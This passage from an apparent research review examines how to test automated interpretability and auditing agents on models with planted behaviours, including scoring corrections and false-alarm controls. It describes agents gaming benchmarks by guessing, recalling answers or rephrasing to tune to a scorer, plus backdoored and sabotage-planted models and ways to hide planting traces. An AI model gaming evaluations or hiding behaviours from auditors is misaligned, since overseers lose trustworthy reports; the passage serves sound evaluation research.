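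The other tools therefore mostly failed to distinguish what a model represents from what it uses, much as the readings in the CHIVE experiments rarely linked a behaviour to its cause.

### Why the failures count for more than the successes

Pando's negative results deserve more trust than its positive ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with a simple rule over labelled facts are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. The positive results for gradients are weaker evidence because Pando is unusually easy for them. Every fact has its own words in the prompt, and the tool only has to add up the scores for those words. A real model might respond to something that no particular words express, such as a user's apparent expertise, and success on Pando is poor evidence that gradients would work in that case.

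The negative results have limits too. The sparse autoencoders came from earlier work on the original Gemma, not on the fine-tuned models, and a single model, GPT-5.1, interpreted every tool's output. Better-fitted tools or a better interpreting model might get better results.

Training may also have damaged the target models. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car models with preference pairs, keeping the same rules. The originals had 85.7% of Gemma's chat quality, and a language model could tell their written reasoning from Gemma's about 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After retraining, it could tell them apart 53% to 58% of the time. Changes in four measures of quality and naturalness accounted for 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's accuracy changed. This is a correlation, but the way the models were trained may partly explain why the logit lens did badly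 on Pando.

Some of the rules are also simpler than they look. Wang and colleagues assigned yes and no to the ends of each tree at random, so both answers to a question can lead to the same decision, which makes the question irrelevant. They found that 10 of 20 rules meant to use two facts really depended on one, as did 2 of 20 meant to use three. Agents recovered a rule much more often when it was close to a single-fact rule. Luck also affects accuracy, which ranged from 47% to 87% across five runs with RelP on the same three-fact model, so a single run provides little information about any one model.

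### Five shortcuts and their countermeasures

Agents can pass planted tests without understanding the target in at least five ways, and researchers have proposed or tried a countermeasure to each.

| Shortcut | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from a few likely answers | Giving every head in the entity-tracking circuit the commonest label scores 62.5% | Correct for chance, and include a baseline that knows the possible answers |
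| Recalling a published answer | Claude listed most of the indirect-object circuit without an experiment | Use unpublished or randomly generated targets |
| Asking the model | Many model organisms admit to their behaviour | Train models to give no reasons or false ones, and compare tools with prompting alone |
| Reading the fingerprint of the planting | Activations on unrelated text reveal the subject of the fine-tuning | Check for a readable trace, and plant the behaviour in less conspicuous ways |
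| Tuning to the scorer | An agent rephrased one explanation 45 times for a 2% gain | Keep some targets hidden, use several scorers and inspect the experiments |

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues tested how well a program could guess a model's decisions without looking inside it. The program generates 200,000 decision trees, discards any that contradict the ten known decisions, and takes a vote among the rest on each new case. It scored 77.1% on models without trained reasons, 76.3% on those with true reasons and 78.5% on those with false ones. These scores are about level with the simple gradient's, and the last almost matched RelP's on the same group.

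Knowing what kind of answer the testers had planted therefore helped nearly as much as the best white-box tool. An agent developed on Pando could learn that the answer is always a small tree, which would raise its score but would not help on a real network. Testers could remove this advantage by giving every method the form of the answer or by varying the form between targets.

Random generation protects against recall only while the answers stay private. Zhong and colleagues have released their models, and later language models could train on material about them, but new trees are easy to generate.

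Szablewski and colleagues offer the most thorough countermeasures to the fingerprint, using distilled models and versions matched for how often they show the behaviour. Pando's original models already have little of this fingerprint. When Wang and colleagues applied Patchscope to them, an average of only 1.4% of the resulting words were related to the planted task.

Wang and colleagues also propose merging a planted model with the original:

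W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted,

where W stands for a model's weights and q is between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the planted model is unchanged, and at q = 0 the planting is gone. They tried this on a medical model with a bias about young patients. At q = 0.8, it gave the biased answer about as often as before. As q fell, its medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original's, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak. The model had almost no readable trace before merging, so this result shows that merging can undo general damage, not that it can hide a strong trace. Wang and colleagues warn that testers could also over-optimise the measures of realism themselves.

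Pando also provides a small test of tuning to the scorer. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours improving an agent. It tried 78 versions and used only car models without trained reasons to guide its changes. The final agent beat RelP by 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 on the film and policy models, and 0.8 on models with false reasons. Tuning would produce a gain that shrinks outside the development set, as this one did, but all three differences are within the margin of error. The hidden targets also had decision-tree rules, so they could not show whether the agent had specialised in decision trees.

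### Correcting a score for several guesses

Suppose that a test has 20 possible behaviours, each equally common, and that an agent may list five guesses per model. The agent succeeds if any guess is right. Five different guesses chosen at random succeed 5/20 = 25% of the time. If s is the agent's score and c is the score from guessing, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c).

An agent that scores 55% has a corrected score of (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%. This could mean the agent identified the behaviour in 40% of models and guessed on the rest, since 40% + 60% × 25% = 55%.

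The table compares this agent with one that gets a single guess. The last row is for the case where the five most common behaviours account for half of all the models and a guesser knows which five they are.

| Test | Raw score | Score from guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, equally common behaviours | 40% | 5% | 37% |
| Five guesses, equally common behaviours | 55% | 25% | 40% |
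| Five guesses, five behaviours make up half the models | 55% | 50% | 10% |

The first two agents are about equally good, even though their raw scores differ by 15 points. The third has learned very little beyond which behaviours are common.

If agents answer in their own words, testers can't calculate c from the number of options. They can estimate it by grading an agent's list of guesses about one model against the behaviours of other models. If these mismatched lists succeed 30% of the time, a raw score of 55% is corrected to (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 36%. This also lowers the scores of agents that make vague guesses, such as "the model sometimes flatters users", which would fit many models.

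An agent that had memorised the 14 behaviours in AuditBench could guess the same ten every time and succeed in 71% of runs without asking the model anything. That is well above the published agent's average, even on the easiest type of target. There is no sign that the published agent knew the list, but later models could learn it because the benchmark is public.

### Targets with nothing planted

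An agent that always reports a hidden behaviour can do well on a test in which every model has one. Requiring ten guesses makes this problem worse, because the agent cannot answer that it found nothing. Testers need to include some models with nothing planted to measure false alarms.

Suppose an agent flags 90% of models with a hidden behaviour and 20% of models without one. On a test made up only of models with planted behaviours, the agent would score 90%. If a company used it to audit 100 models, five of which had a hidden behaviour, it would flag an average of 4.5 of those five and 19 of the other 95. About four in five flags would be false alarms.

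Few studies include enough clean targets to estimate how often an auditor wrongly accuses one. The Anthropic audit that caught three models with planted sabotage also cleared both models without it. But an auditor who wrongly accused half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez at the University of Oxford, proposes tests that come close to this. In one, the target model has a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and the system has to notice that something is wrong without being told what to look for. Barez also proposes counting how often an explanation leads a human expert to reject a correct prediction. Running the same open-ended search on models without a backdoor would measure how often the system itself raises false alarms.

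A model with nothing planted may still have odd behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues found many in ordinary versions of Gemma and Qwen, so testers cannot mark every report about an unmodified model as wrong. They could instead ask the agent about a specific behaviour and sample the model's answers to confirm that the behaviour is absent. For claims about mechanisms, a cleaner control is a network with random weights, which Heap and colleagues recommend as a baseline.

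### Whether known answers are enough

The case for testing methods on systems with known answers is older than today's language models. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and could record or disable any of them while the chip started up one of three video games.

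Disabling one transistor at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors were necessary for some games but not others. Each of these only helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, but somebody who did not know the chip's design might conclude that it has a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Other methods recovered real signals, including the chip's clock, but did not explain how the chip processes information.

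These results resemble published findings about brains, and Jonas and Kording could tell how little the methods had explained only because engineers understand the chip. They argue that methods should work on a processor before anyone relies on them for a brain. They also advise caution about generalising between the two, because evolution and a small team of engineers produce very different systems.

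One of InterpBench's creators has defended the same approach for neural networks. When the answer is known, the remaining problem is making the target realistic enough, and better benchmarks of this kind might solve it.

Sceptics doubt that this would settle the matter. Testers who train a network realistically cannot be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected, and if they force it to learn a particular one, that algorithm or the training may be unrealistic. On this view, known-answer tests are worth building, but a rising score is weaker evidence of progress than it is on a programming test, which measures the skill itself. Researchers still have to look for other ways they could be fooling themselves.

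Both sides support building the tests and disagree mainly about how much a good score proves. The microprocessor study supports using the tests to expose weak methods, but it has no example of a method that passed on the chip and then worked on a brain, so it cannot show that a pass means much.

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues avoid part of the dilemma by grading predictions of their models' decisions, which anyone can check by running the models. They do not claim that the models store explicit decision trees. An agent could still predict every decision correctly and be wrong about how the network reaches them, so this kind of score cannot replace a test of mechanisms.

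Barez suggests a way to get ground truth without planting it. If an agent says which components cause a fault, researchers can change those components and check whether the fault disappears in new cases and other abilities are unharmed. This would work on a real network, but the agenda only proposes the test and reports no results. Even a successful repair would not prove the explanation correct, because changing either of two separate sets of neurons can sometimes have the same effect on an answer.

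A harder version would have the agent predict an intervention's side effects before making it. Barez gives the example of a component that seems to represent a patient's age but represents medical risk in general. Suppressing it might remove a bias against older patients, which would appear to confirm that the component represents age. It would also stop the model from using other risk factors, and an agent that had described the component as an age detector would not have predicted that.
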